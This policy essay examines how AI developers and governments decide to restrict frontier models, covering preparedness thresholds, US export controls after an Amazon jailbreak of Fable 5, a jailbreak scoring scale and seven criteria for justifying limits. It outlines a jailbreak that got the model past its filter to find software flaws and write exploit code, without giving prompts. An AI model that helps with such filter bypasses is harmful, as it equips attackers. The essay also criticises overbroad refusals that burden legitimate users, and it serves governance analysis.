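OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. That is why OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 instead of only holding back the launch.

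"Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold. OpenAI explained in 2025 that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of its board oversees them, but outsiders have no vote.

OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a rule that covered only public release wouldn't have applied to them.

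Commey writes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger testing, safeguards and security once a model crosses a threshold. According to Toh and Jain, Google DeepMind's framework also ties dangerous abilities to tighter security and controls on deployment.

Anthropic recently said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). ABC News reported that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Weeks later, Anthropic announced its training delay and the 14-day wait before using new models for research. Amodei called these steps voluntary, so the threshold apparently didn't require them.

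Thresholds have been a poor guide to what companies withhold. Astra reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold and went on sale two days after the company announced it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public although its policy didn't require it to. Both decisions could be right, because a threshold measures only the model. Commey calls such a threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". If two models are equally capable but criminals already have a substitute for only one, withholding the other would achieve much more.

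Thresholds for catastrophic risk also don't cover many of the limits ordinary users meet, such as a ban on naming people in photographs.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US government overrode Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards three days after Fable 5's launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software flaws, something its filter should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Department of Commerce on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

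Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models that were already public. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the jailbreak's marginal risk was close to zero.

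The government has given a much less detailed explanation. It cited national security when it issued the order. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company about "significant progress" and its commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Those are reasons to expect better cooperation, but they don't explain why this jailbreak justified a ban.

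The best argument for the government is that on June 12 it couldn't be sure how far the bypass went, since a trick that unlocks one behaviour may unlock others. It was reasonable to check a filter that experts had already beaten. That would justify a pause long enough to run the comparison with other models, but it is harder to see why it took nearly three weeks.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the main effect of the controls was to add a filter that blocks work weaker models would do anyway.

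The government and Anthropic seem to have used different standards, with the government acting because a bypass existed and Anthropic asking what the bypass made possible beyond existing tools. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) summarises the company's warning that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases. The warning is probably correct, since Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and British government testers had already found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

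### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded by drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) described the plan as a shared scoring system with a playbook for responding. The draft has four criteria, and Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak suggests how that jailbreak might score.

| Criterion | What would score high | The Amazon jailbreak |
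|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It greatly speeds up even an expert | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, since it unlocked one kind of behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try | Unclear |
| Discoverability | People can find it online | Unclear, though experts had found it within days of launch |

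The June proposal doesn't specify how to combine the scores. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the company adds them up. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, but is broad, easy to use and well known, would score 9 out of 12. Multiplying the scores would give it zero, which is closer to its actual severity.

The draft is also mainly a guide for developers. Anthropic promised to start preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to do devastating damage to power grids. Anthropic noted that governments have no agreed standard for when to act either, but the four scores alone wouldn't give them one, because someone would still have to decide which score justifies taking a model away from the public.

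### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York regulate the most advanced AI models, but none of their laws sets a test score at which a developer must withhold a model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to decide, before releasing a model, whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

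California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish any general restrictions on its use and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but the company writes those rules and can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification.

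New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers the models OpenAI releases and, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, some that the company uses only internally. In its announcement of the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

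All three laws mainly address the danger of releasing too much, so a developer that blocks far more than it needs to doesn't break any of them. Liability also gives developers a reason to be cautious. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't help a biologist when a filter stops their project.

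### Who should decide

A developer can act immediately and knows its model best, but it doesn't bear all the consequences. Commey writes a developer's payoff from a release policy r as U(r) = π(r) − χJ(r), where π is profit, J is total harm, and χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. Suppose χ is one tenth. If a general release would earn $30 million more than restricted access but cause $200 million more harm, the developer would bear only $20 million of the extra harm and would release the model. If instead restricted access would earn $30 million more but expose defenders to an extra $200 million of harm from attacks, the developer would restrict the model, even though a general release would do less harm.

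*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, wanted to slow. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him arguing that one company's defection can put the public at risk, even if all the others are careful.

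In June, two days before the export controls, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He based the proposal on the US aviation regulator, The Decoder reported. Qualified outsiders would test each model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, much as inspectors check an aircraft before it flies.

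His November proposals would also let the government block training and internal use. He said such decisions need a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Toh and Jain propose that regulating bodies sort AI systems into three access tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, researchers and businesses would register for more capable ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most advanced. A system gets a tier for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest tier applies:

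T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A fairly weak model that could acquire money and create other agents might therefore be placed in the top tier for its autonomy alone. The rule stops a developer from using three good scores to offset one serious danger. But one mistaken score can also keep a useful system from the public, so the rule favours restriction.

Toh and Jain propose that an independent body certify the tiers, though they acknowledge that the science of testing models is still young. They also expect some developers to publish dangerous weights anyway.

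Giving a public authority the final decision has other problems. Its mistakes affect every user at once, as may have happened in June. Strict rules can also favour large companies that can afford the tests, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Congress may not create such an authority soon. One of the academics Stanton interviewed expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, though another thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

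A shared standard with outside testers would be quicker to set up. Lotz reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards on the same day as Amodei's November essay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments. Amodei would require companies to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. But as long as the standard is voluntary, a company can ignore it, and testers depend on the developer for access.

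The best arrangement probably divides the work among developers, outside testers and a public authority. A developer must be able to impose a limit as soon as it finds a danger. Outside testers can then check its evidence against a shared standard, and the public authority can delay a release if the developer ignores their findings. The authority should also hear complaints from people whom a limit shuts out. Amodei's five principles cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the whole industry. They all guard against moving too fast, but they don't include a way for people shut out by a limit to appeal it.

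### Seven criteria

Commey's proposed release memorandum is a good starting point. In it, the developer would state the period its decision covers, list the groups it affects, and estimate how likely each group is to have the capability with and without a release. The developer would also give its evidence for how much harm or protection each group would produce, and say what would lead it to reconsider the decision.

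The memorandum is about whether to release a model, so it needs additions to cover filters and missing features. The cases since 2019 suggest seven criteria, each open to a serious objection.

1. **A named harm.** The developer should say who could get hurt and how. A detailed answer could give attackers ideas, but "help with making a virus more contagious" is specific enough to judge and teaches nobody how to do it.

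2. **Evidence of marginal risk.** The developer should compare the feature with what people can already use. Critics can fairly reply that a company that waits for proof will act too late. It should therefore be able to impose a limit first and finish the comparison afterwards, especially before an irreversible step such as publishing weights.

3. **The narrowest workable limit.** Narrow limits take longer to build, and attackers can probe their edges more easily. This is a good reason to start with a wide limit, but the reason expires once the developer has a narrower one that works.

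4. **A measured cost.** People who give up on a product don't show up in its usage data, so any figure will be too low. Developers can get closer by testing harmless requests from each affected profession. They should also report the cost to the worst-affected users, because an average over everyone can hide it.

5. **Disclosure to users.** Users should know that a limit exists and when it has changed their answer. Disclosure does help attackers probe the limit, but the developer can keep the exact boundary secret without hiding the whole limit, as Anthropic first did with Fable 5's limit on AI development.

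6. **A route for legitimate users.** Every exception gives attackers another way in, and vetting favours organisations with good paperwork. The checks should therefore depend on the danger. For emergencies, Commey suggests a vetted model that responders run on their own computers, or special access for one incident, with secure logs and a review afterwards. Hugging Face could have used either after its break-in.

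7. **A condition and a date for review.** A fixed date may tempt a company to lift a limit before it is safe. But the date only has to force a decision, which can be to keep the limit. Commey would also start a review early if a comparable foreign model appeared, if running models became much cheaper, if users removed the safeguards, or if defenders failed to install promised protections.

The criteria shouldn't all carry the same weight. A limit with no named harm has no safety justification, but a developer can add a missing cost estimate later. In an emergency, it is reasonable to ask the developer to name the harm, disclose the limit and set a review date on the first day, and to meet the other criteria within weeks.

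### Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic's original block on nearly all biology questions met these criteria fairly well at launch. The company named the harm, help with biological weapons, and told users of its apps when the filter switched them to another model. Its evidence of marginal risk was decent but inconclusive, because the tests on viruses and crop disease didn't show how much closer an attacker would get to a weapon.

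The filter was obviously not narrow, but it was still the narrowest workable limit in June, before Anthropic had built a more precise one.

The block did worst on measuring the burden on users, because Anthropic's published average hid how heavily the refusals fell on biologists. Anthropic also planned to make the block more precise after launch but set no date for reviewing it. The wide block was therefore justified only until the more precise filter was ready in August.

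The narrower block that remained needs its own justification. For instance, Anthropic should explain what danger it prevents by refusing to match medicines to a patient's genes. The route for professionals was also incomplete because it was open only to US organisations at first.

### Face identification in GPT-4 with vision

OpenAI's refusal to identify people in photographs meets the criteria less well. The harm to privacy is easy to name, but the marginal risk is harder to show because PimEyes was already better at identifying strangers.

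OpenAI could plausibly have argued that many more people would look up strangers if they could do it inside a chatbot they already used, but it needed evidence for this. It published how often the model refused, which shows that the limit worked but not what users lost because of it. Blind users and Be My Eyes had to explain that themselves.

The block on describing faces is too broad, because a description needn't reveal anyone's name. The ban on naming people is more defensible, though it covered even the long dead. An exception for blind users' friends who had agreed to be named would create its own privacy problem, because the app would have to compare every face in the room with the stored pictures, including the faces of people who hadn't agreed.

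OpenAI disclosed the ban and said its policy was open to revision. A review date would have required the company to decide whether blind users should get special consideration.
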